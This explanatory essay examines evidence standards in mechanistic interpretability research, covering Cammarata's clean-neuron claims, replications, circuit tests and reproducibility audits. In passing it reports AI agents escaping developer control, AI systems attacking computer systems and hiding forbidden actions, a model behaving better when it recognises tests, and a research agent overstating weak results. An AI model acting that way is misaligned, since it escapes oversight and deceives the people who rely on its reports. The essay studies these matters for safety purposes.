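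A reader suggested testing methods on networks whose algorithm the researchers already know. Furman supported the idea but saw a trade-off. Researchers can't be sure which algorithm a realistically trained network has learned, but a network forced to learn a particular algorithm may not resemble a real one. The trojan benchmark has the second problem.

His contrast with the rest of machine learning may overstate how well benchmarks filter out bad results. In the commentary to *Methodological disaster zone*, a song about interpretability research, Chris Potts points to post-training, the stage at which developers refine a model after its initial training and one of the best-funded areas of AI research. Some reports found that supposed breakthroughs in post-training came from test data leaking into training, while other papers found the opposite. Potts notes that post-training researchers carried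 on and made progress without declaring a crisis.

Relying on metrics can also stop good work too early. A forum commenter on *the pragmatic interpretability trap* worried that researchers who have to improve a metric will abandon attempts to understand a model before those attempts have had time to succeed. The tanh episode shows the opposite danger, since the metrics there would have encouraged researchers to continue with a bad idea.

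The two sides have worked together. Casper and Joshua Batson of Anthropic, who had worked on the tanh penalty, are both co-authors of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). But the field has still not agreed on how to judge an explanation. In their November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues list cherry-picking among the current problems with evaluation, including testing a method only on capabilities where it performs well. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that researchers often report a circuit as a single estimate when the result is unstable.

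*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four common families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and useful for prediction. None meets all three standards, and sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) cites the review by Räuker and colleagues on the dangers of small sets of examples. It proposes measuring how much of a model's behaviour a circuit explains, much as statisticians report the share of variance that a regression explains. This would be an improvement on a gallery of examples, but two circuits could have the same score and leave very different parts of the behaviour unexplained, so someone would still have to look at what each one missed.

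## Neural Networks Are Already Clean, October 2026

Researchers still disagreed about how to judge an explanation when Goodfire published Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on its website on October 15, 2026. Cammarata reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron and the car circuit, but his main, broader claim is that people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. In 2020, *Curve Detectors*, which he co-wrote, had stated as common knowledge that "not every neuron is meaningful".

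Like the early Distill articles, the essay is long, interactive and self-published, and Cammarata argues from the many neurons he has examined. Unlike them, it gives percentages for the typical neuron in its opening summary. He labels it an informal research essay and a working hypothesis, although its title sounds like a settled conclusion. Goodfire's technical paper came out 26 days later, after the press had covered the claims.

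### A retrained InceptionV1

The highest figure comes from a new version of InceptionV1. In the original network, Cammarata and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. He now blames weak interpretability tools and flaws in the architecture that overloaded the later layers. He trained a network of the same size on the same data, using improvements engineers have since found that help deep layers learn better. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easily interpretable.

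He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that all were largely legible. Neurons in the smaller versions had broader meanings, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several neurons for them.

This is much better evidence about typical neurons than a gallery, because the figure describes a whole layer and readers can browse the network themselves. But "easily interpretable" is a judgement, and the figure would be stronger evidence if a blinded rater had scored these neurons mixed with neurons from the original network.

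It also describes a different network from the one in the early case studies. If a better architecture produces clean neurons, messy ones aren't inevitable, but we still wouldn't know what the original messy neurons were doing. To find out, Cammarata retrained the original architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find. He concluded that they had expanded to cover reasonable, neighbouring subjects. Looking for the worst cases is the opposite of cherry-picking, but his conclusion relies on the word "reasonable", which is as flexible as "recursive generalization".

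### Counting jobs in Qwen3-32B

For language models, Cammarata's main figures come from what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The audits counted "poles", meaning the two signs that a neuron's activation can have. InceptionV1's neurons never go below zero, but a neuron in a model like Qwen3-32B multiplies two numbers that it calculates from its input:

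activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones to nearly zero. If the gate is strongly positive, the activation has the same sign as "up". The neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the model's residual stream, so a negative activation has the opposite effect of a positive one.

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

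Treating the two signs separately is sensible because they have opposite effects, but it makes neurons look simpler than counting them whole would. If every neuron responded to one thing when positive and an unrelated thing when negative, each pole would have one job even though every neuron had two. If 3% of poles are not understood, between 3% and 6% of neurons have at least one such pole.

The result also depends on how far down the activation range the auditors look and on what they count as one thing. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the Titanic that also fires, more weakly, on stories of other voyages and on technologies of the era such as steam engines. Suppose such a neuron fires on 1,000 passages. The 10 that activate it most strongly are about the Titanic, the next 90 are about other voyages, and the remaining 900 are about steam engines.

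| Passages examined | Jobs found by a strict judge | Jobs found by a lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest 1% | 1 (the Titanic) | 1 (the age of steamships) |
| Strongest 10% | 2 (the Titanic, other voyages) | 1 (the age of steamships) |
| All | 3 (the Titanic, other voyages, steam engines) | 1 (the age of steamships) |

Auditors must also define a strong activation. In a sample of a million tokens, "the top 1%" always means 10,000 tokens, while "at least half the maximum" might mean only 20. Cammarata prefers to follow each neuron's own range and is somewhat against standardizing the rule. That makes sense for someone studying one neuron closely, but it would make the 90% figure hard for another team to reproduce.

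Imperfect tools can make neurons look less clean than they are. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions, but it was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to appear. The auditing tool missed this because it used only earlier text. Cammarata says that when his team looks closely, apparently unrelated functions almost always have an explanation like this. He may be right, but the neurons that look clean need to be rechecked too, because rechecking only the apparent failures can only raise the share of clean neurons.

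In the sets he examined more closely, he judges from strong activations that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. This is a weaker claim than saying that each neuron has one job. He notes that the samples were relatively small, but the essay's opening summary doesn't give their size. If 3 poles in a random 100 were not understood, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 0.6% to 8.5%. With 30 in 1,000, it would be about 2% to 4.3%.

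Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so if Cammarata's figures are correct, the remaining 2% to 4% would still be roughly 65,000 to 130,000 unexplained poles. This makes more concrete a worry that a forum reader raised in 2020, that researchers might explain 95% of a network while something dangerous sat in the other 5%.

Cammarata didn't think a single score was very important. He had taken the number out of a draft, but early reviewers "felt unanchored without even a rough number". This is rare direct evidence of what readers wanted from this kind of publication: an estimate of the typical case, which the early galleries had seldom included. Cammarata warned against optimizing the score or holding it too tightly, but people tend to leave out such warnings when they repeat a number.

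### Headlines and a possible sale

The day after the essay appeared, 高 announced in a Leiphone headline that AI was not a black box and that 99% of neurons were clearly visible. The headline omitted that the 99% refers to one layer of an image network. The essay's estimates for a language model are lower and harder to summarize.

One researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history, and another called it the most important AI paper of the year, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. AI agents had escaped their developers' control and caused disruption online that summer, so the industry was eager for better ways to oversee them.

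Chris Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI alignment theory nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Neel Nanda thought Cammarata used the word "readable" too loosely.

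Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% probably describe different things. Cammarata is estimating the share of neurons a person can label. A label such as "the Titanic" doesn't explain how the neuron works with others to produce an answer. Qwen3-32B has about 1.3 trillion pairs of neurons from different layers. Many may hardly interact, but researchers would have to find out which ones matter. Hilton's number is probably a rough judgement rather than a measurement, and it is hard to say what 100% understanding would mean. Still, someone could accept every label in the audit and agree with most of Hilton's criticism.

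Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far. He told MIT Technology Review that the news was good but not a full solution, and that he hoped it would encourage AI safety researchers, who had few reasons for optimism.

Goodfire also had a lot of money at stake. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. On November 16, OpenAI named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside groups that would examine its models and safeguards from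 inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

The talks started before the essay appeared, so the essay can't have caused them. They show that a persuasive account of readable neurons could be worth far more in 2026 than the readership Distill had offered its authors, but they don't show that this affected Cammarata's results. He was also arguing against the need for methods that break a network into new parts, including one that Goodfire itself had developed.

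### The companion paper

Goodfire published the technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on November 10. In it, Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another Alibaba model, which uses a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The experts chosen for a token in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total.

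For every token, the team kept the 320 neurons with the strongest activations (7.8%) and set the other 3,776 to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. Loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so a higher loss means worse predictions. If the loss started at 2, a 2.9% rise would mean the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 6%.

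The experiment shows that most of these neurons contribute little to the prediction of any one token, but not that anyone can understand the 320 that remain. A network could use only ten neurons at a time, each responding to a mixture that nobody can describe. A computation can also use every input and still be easy to explain, as when averaging the brightness of all the pixels in a photograph. Sparsity is useful because it gives researchers fewer things to examine.

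To test legibility more directly, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped these patterns into "modes". They found that most neurons have either a single mode or one that matters far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. This approach avoids some of the arguments about what counts as one subject, because it is based on what the network does with a neuron's output. But the researchers still have to decide how similar two patterns must be to count as one mode.

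They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, for much the same reason that wrong explanations could score well in OpenAI's 2023 project. If a neuron fires only on "Colorado" but its description says "US states", random text will seldom mention another state and reveal the mistake.

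Predicting the neuron's activation on each token is harder, because the same wrong description would predict that it fires on "Texas" too. When the team replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description, they undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. The agents also wrote passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. That is good evidence that the descriptions capture what makes a neuron fire most strongly, but, like feature visualization, it only covers extreme activations.

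Tigges and colleagues partly answer that objection. In their model, neurons have most of their influence at activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so an explanation that covers only these extremes may be more useful than the experiments on image networks suggested. They acknowledge that their descriptions are less precise for weaker activations.

Their paper also includes baselines that use random directions instead of neurons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) explains why such controls matter. The title refers to a neuroscience study in which researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found apparent signs of a response. Méloux and colleagues write that several interpretability methods similarly produce plausible explanations for untrained networks. The 90% figure needs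 the same kind of control because random directions in BERT had shown patterns as often as neurons did.

### Twenty-three open models

The essay had promised that the companion paper would cover models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. But on November 28, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) pointed out that the paper's sparsity figures all come from one much smaller model. It also tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models and 17 were dense, meaning every token passes through all the neurons.

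The group fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needed about twenty times as many.

| Dense family | Range of model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
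|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Whether large models are becoming cleaner depends on the purpose. The falling share of active neurons supports Cammarata's view that larger networks divide up their work more finely. For someone trying to explain a particular answer, the number of active neurons matters more. If 2% to 4% of the active neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model were impossible to interpret, as in Cammarata's audit of a different model, each token would involve roughly 6,000 to 11,000 uninterpretable neurons. These counts may be too high, because the test selects neurons by activation strength, and a better selection rule might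 need fewer.

The group also found that the 7.8% in Goodfire's paper didn't count the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues had kept all 512 of these neurons, and counting them gives (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512), or about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked the shared neurons together with the rest, the model needed 12% to stay within the same limit, which is substantially more than 7.8% but still a small share.

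The group also tested whether neurons were selective, meaning that their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens. Neurons in the experts looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router had sent them. The sorting alone could cause this, since if a router sent only legal documents to one expert, every neuron there would seem to specialize in law. To check, the group sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items, instead of the router. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons then looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent cleanness came from the sorting. The group hadn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on token identity, and cautioned that the result might not apply there.

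The post's title claims more than its experiments show. The experiments test whether models are clean in the sense of being sparse, but Cammarata mainly claims that people can understand the neurons.

### Other checks, and the comparison with 2020

Another forum reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, November 14, 2026), questioned the texts Goodfire had used. It argued that interpretability methods have to work on unusual inputs because they are supposed to help people anticipate unexpected behaviour. It proposed testing the explanations on nonsense, on attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggested checking whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour any better than reading the prompt does. The BERT experiments of 2021 support the general concern, since a neuron's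 apparent meaning changed with the dataset.

Earlier evidence from outside Goodfire also supports Cammarata's case for studying neurons directly. In November 2025, researchers at Transluce reported that neurons could be as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as the features of sparse autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues presented that finding at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

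Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic (one on its fellowship programme), published further support on November 23. They found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. They also studied how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This suggests that researchers can interpret some combinations of neurons, which Cammarata had left as an open question.

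Shone and Dunlap (2026) then tried using neurons for practical safety work in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They report that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons were about as good as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. Stephen Casper had wanted this kind of comparison with competing tools in 2023. The work didn't come from Goodfire, though Anthropic is one of Goodfire's backers.

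The companion paper and the new outside checks all appeared within 44 days of the essay. Checking had been far slower after Olah and colleagues published *Zoom In* on March 10, 2020. Almost none of the invited criticism appeared in the Distill thread, and the new reading of the car circuit came more than six years later, from one of the original authors. InceptionV1 was public and OpenAI put its neurons online in April 2020, so access to the network doesn't explain the difference. By 2026 many more people had the skills to check such work, and AI agents could run many of the experiments. *Zoom In* had also offered no comparable measurement to repeat, while the companion paper gave outsiders a simple procedure and a number to compare with their own. inneratom-ai applied that procedure to 23 models in 18 days.

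However, the quick checks mostly covered what was easy to measure, such as the loss after removing neurons. Deciding whether a neuron has one job takes judgement, and at the end of November the 90% figure still rested on Goodfire's own audits. The group that ran the 23-model test said its next study would have people or models label neurons to test that figure.

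## Whether peer-reviewed papers did better, and how laboratories changed course

Goodfire, Anthropic and OpenAI published much of their interpretability research on their own websites, without conference review. If the lack of review caused the reliance on selected examples, papers that passed review should rely on them less. One of the best-known reviewed case studies is about how a language model chooses between two names.

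### Mary, John and 26 attention heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained in *Interpretability in the Wild* how the language model GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. The team worked at the AI safety organization Redwood Research and presented the paper in 2023 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

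They chose the task partly because a person can see how to solve it, which is to pick whichever of the two names isn't the subject of the last clause. Cammarata's team had also chosen curve detectors partly because they were easy to test.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one position in the text to another. The researchers worked backwards from the model's answer. To test a head, they replaced its contribution with the one it makes for a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how much the model's preference for "Mary" fell. They arrived at a circuit of 26 heads that works in three main steps:

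1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. Others use this to steer later heads away from "John".
3. "Name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

The paper describes the circuit as 1.1% of the model's combinations of head and text position. The circuit includes 18% of the model's heads. Both figures are correct, but the first makes the circuit sound much smaller.

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit against three criteria. They measured how strongly the model's output favored one name over the other by taking the difference between the two names' scores. This difference averaged 3.56, so the model typically assigned "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John".

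| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the circuit perform as well when the other heads are knocked out? | It kept 87% of the difference |
| Completeness | Does removing any set of its heads affect the circuit and the whole model equally? | Roughly, for random sets and whole classes of heads, but a deliberate search found sets where the two differed by up to 3.09 |
| Minimality | Does every head matter? | Each changed the difference by at least 1% of its original size in some setting |

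The completeness test is needed because some parts of a network can take over when others are removed. When the researchers knocked out all the name movers, the difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They added eight of these "backup" heads to the circuit, but the search showed that something important was still missing. The paper's introduction says that the circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests".

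A simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score, while the 26-head circuit fell short by 0.46. On faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would have looked like the better explanation, but random knockouts easily showed that it was incomplete.

The team also made a prediction that could have failed. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should confuse it. Inserting the sentence "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated John's name again instead, the rate was 0.4%. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have found these sentences without knowing about the circuit.

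This paper reports more about its own failures than most of the early Distill articles did. However, it explains only one behaviour, using sentences built from 15 templates, and its criteria cannot show whether other behaviours have similar circuits.

Peer review may not explain the tests either. Wang and colleagues cite the Google team's BERT study as a reason for setting criteria and the review that Casper co-wrote as a reason for trying the confusing sentences, and they thank Casper for feedback. All of this was already in the version they released the year before the conference. The reasons they gave came from the field's critics, though they may also have been anticipating reviewers' questions.

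### Stricter tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, asked how close published circuits come to an ideal in which the circuit does all of the work and contains nothing unnecessary. They devised three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random example, the circuit and the whole model should be about equally likely to do better.
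- **Independence:** after the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the whole model's performance.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant connection added at random.

Two of the six circuits came from transformers that researchers had built to run known programs, so the right answer was available. Researchers had found the other four by hand.

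| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (predicting a variable name in Python documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (completing a date range with a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

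The docstring circuit, from a forum post, and the induction circuit, which Anthropic first described in its self-published series, both did better than the indirect-object circuit, from an ICLR paper. This comparison doesn't support the idea that conference review selects cleaner circuits. It also doesn't show that forum posts are more reliable, because the induction and docstring circuits are small ones in toy transformers, where a clean result is easier to get.

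The indirect-object circuit did well on easier tests, reproducing the model's behaviour better than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its connections, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect. They concluded that the discovered circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

Some of the results depend on how researchers remove parts of the model. When the team replaced activations with ones from a similar sentence, removing either of these two circuits did more damage than removing the entire model. This strange result disappeared when they set the activations to zero instead. They also didn't measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a problem, so passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one.

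Researchers have continued to study the same task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token, the sentences are easy to vary, and earlier work on the circuit is available for comparison. These are sensible reasons, and repeated study has exposed many of the circuit's flaws. But much of what the field knows about testing circuits now comes from one sentence pattern in one small, old model.

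### An audit of ten papers

Lin and Liu's *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (May 2026) addresses a different weakness. It concerns the conditions that must hold before an experiment can support a causal claim. The backup heads show why these conditions matter. Knocking out the name movers barely changed GPT-2's answers, but we can conclude from this that the name movers do little only if we assume that no other heads could replace them.

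A single coder classified ten papers on four points:

- how explicitly the abstract makes a causal claim
- whether the main text states the assumptions behind it in a dedicated section, partly or not at all
- whether the authors ran a test that could have refuted the claim, or at least checked how sensitive it was
- whether they treated a score such as faithfulness as causal evidence without saying what else had to be true

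None of the ten had a dedicated section on assumptions, and none received full marks for a test that could have refuted its claim. Two of the papers were Anthropic's self-published studies of sparse autoencoders from 2023 and 2024. The other eight came from conferences or workshops. Lin and Liu don't compare the two groups, but their published codes make it possible:

| | Self-published (2 papers) | Conference or workshop (8 papers) |
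|---|---|---|
| Discussed assumptions at least partly | 0 | 6 |
| Checked sensitivity at least partly | 0 | 3 |
| Clearly separated scores from causal evidence | 0 | 2 |

The reviewed papers did better on every row, but two self-published papers are far too few to establish a difference. Four of the ten papers didn't discuss their assumptions. If venue made no difference, both self-published papers would be among those four about 13% of the time. Both are also about sparse autoencoders, so the difference could also come from the method. The one reviewed paper on sparse autoencoders partly discussed its assumptions but did no better on the other two rows. Lin and Liu also picked the papers deliberately, and warn that their sample can't show how common these problems are.

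The two papers that clearly distinguished scores from causal evidence were mainly critiques of existing methods. Conferences and workshops also published the audit of OpenAI's neuron explanations, Casper's trojan benchmark and the tests by Shi and colleagues. The main advantage of these venues may therefore be that they give researchers credit for checking other people's work. Distill's Circuits thread invited such criticism but received very little.

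The audit contains mistakes that make one peer-reviewed paper look worse than it is. The coder wrote that Wang and colleagues studied 10 heads and never engaged with the problem of parallel pathways. But their circuit has 26 heads, and they introduced the completeness criterion to deal with that problem. The coder also recorded no attempt at refutation, although Wang and colleagues had looked for failures of completeness and found them.

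Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers. Again, neither coder found a dedicated section on assumptions, but they saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which wouldn't include one. Between 19 and 26 of the papers treated a score as causal evidence, depending on how the researchers resolved the coders' disagreements.

### Running the code

Conference reviewers often lack the time to run a paper's code. For *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent, MechEvalAgent, to do this. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects and reported that over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure and 80% had at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion that didn't match the results.

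Only ten of the 30 projects were human research. An AI research agent had produced the other 20, of which ten were attempts to replicate known findings and ten addressed open questions. The headline percentages combine all three groups, but the paper's more detailed results make it possible to separate the human projects:

- **Coherence:** all 20 AI-generated projects failed the check for error bars or statistical tests. Since 80% of 30 is 24, four of the ten human projects must have had a coherence failure.
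- **Reproducibility:** over 90% of 30 means at least 28 projects, so at least eight of the ten human projects had a failure.

The eight-out-of-ten figure reflects a strict standard. A project failed if it missed any one of up to eleven reproducibility checks, and it had to pass each check in three separate runs. Human projects passed about 79% of all the study's checks on average. A project with that chance of passing each of eleven independent checks would pass them all about 7% of the time. One of the checks penalized repetitive code, and the human judges often disagreed with the agent about it.

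Some of the human failures were more serious. One project lacked the code for two sets of experiments that its paper reported, and another included a notebook file that wouldn't open.

The AI-generated projects had worse problems. One agent, asked to find the indirect-object circuit, wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another calculated a score from only the first 20 examples without saying so. The score on the full dataset was better (0.72 instead of 0.66), so the agent hadn't picked flattering examples, but readers of its report couldn't have known that.

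Three of the paper's authors checked the same projects by hand. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 failures they found, plus 51 they had missed. Its agreement with them was above 80%, but fell to about 45% on average when it couldn't run the code or could read only the written report. Peer review probably misses many of these problems too, because reviewers often work from the report without running the code. Checking a project done by people took a person 3.35 hours on average. Bai and colleagues didn't compare reviewed work with self-published work, so their study can't show which was more reliable.

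### Google DeepMind's proxy tasks

Laboratories were meanwhile changing what they counted as progress. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It would instead work directly on problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence safe.

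One reason they gave was that models had begun to show behaviour worth investigating, such as recognizing when someone was testing them. The other was that the ambitious approach had disappointed them. Sparse autoencoders still left significant errors, and networks compensated for parts that researchers removed, as GPT-2 did with its backup heads.

The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a goal nobody can test yet. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests had dropped to 0%, but largely because it recognized the tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

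DeepMind's team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. In hindsight, the team couldn't say what it meant for the error to shrink but remain substantial. It learned more from testing the autoencoders on tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built from autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were still useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

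This experience supports Casper's call for practical benchmarks. It also supports Olah and Jermyn's warning about metrics, because a precise number with an unclear meaning had misled the team.

A proxy task can be as simple as predicting what a change will do to the model. *Zoom In* had proposed a similar standard for circuits in 2020. Nanda and colleagues add that the evidence shouldn't be stated only in interpretability concepts. Showing that a change makes a model blackmail people more often is better evidence than showing that a feature's top examples look right. They also hold projects on tiny models such as GPT-2 small to a higher standard, because findings there may not apply to modern systems. Arthur Conmy co-wrote both their post and the paper on the indirect-object circuit.

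In the announcement, the team criticizes the field's tastes but doesn't blame Distill or its galleries of neurons. They describe a strong bias among interpretability researchers, including themselves, towards "exciting" and "fancy" techniques. They also expect curiosity-driven research to be overrepresented because researchers enjoy it. This is useful testimony about what researchers like, but it doesn't show that any venue rewarded them for choosing unusual examples.

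One long-standing sceptic of the field was harsher in the comments on the post. The sceptic blamed a "genius worship culture" around Olah and called the outcome entirely foreseeable, but didn't explain how this culture had affected the choice of examples.

Researchers can cherry-pick proxy tasks too. The post opens with the Sonnet case because it is unusually clear, but the team says in a footnote that its confidence comes from many other projects. Readers of *Zoom In* also had to judge a broader claim largely from examples chosen for their clarity.

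The team also lets researchers choose a proxy task after they have found something interesting. If someone tries ten tasks, each with a 5% chance of appearing to work by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Nanda and colleagues recommend comparing results with simpler methods and looking for flaws, which should catch some of these false successes. But readers will again see only the best cases unless researchers also report the tasks they tried and dropped.

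Others thought the team was giving up too much. One commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that asking researchers to justify their work by its near-term impact would steer them away from important discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental. A contributor to the forum discussion *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objected that interpretability methods have to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals and take far fewer resources to use. The research that survives, the contributor argued, may be whatever outperforms those methods, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding.

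Chris Potts, who has co-written several papers on causal explanations of networks, thinks deep causal theories are still worth pursuing. DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should do open-ended basic science, though its members disagree about how many.

### Anthropic's shorter horizon

Anthropic's interpretability team, which includes many of the people behind the early circuits research, described a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that the team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the past year had moved towards research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

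Most of the reasons concern what newer models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written reasoning may reveal less about what it is doing. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to find out why. Lindsey also acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has been easier.

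Investigating an incident is also a case study, but researchers choose it for a different reason than they chose curve detectors or the indirect-object task. They have to explain the incident because it happened, even if the explanation turns out to be messy. This removes selection in which cases are studied, but selection could return if a laboratory publishes only the investigations that reach a satisfying answer.

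Neither laboratory said it changed course because early papers had relied on selected examples, and the practice continued after their priorities changed. In November 2026, the review by Barez and colleagues still listed cherry-picking among the field's current problems.
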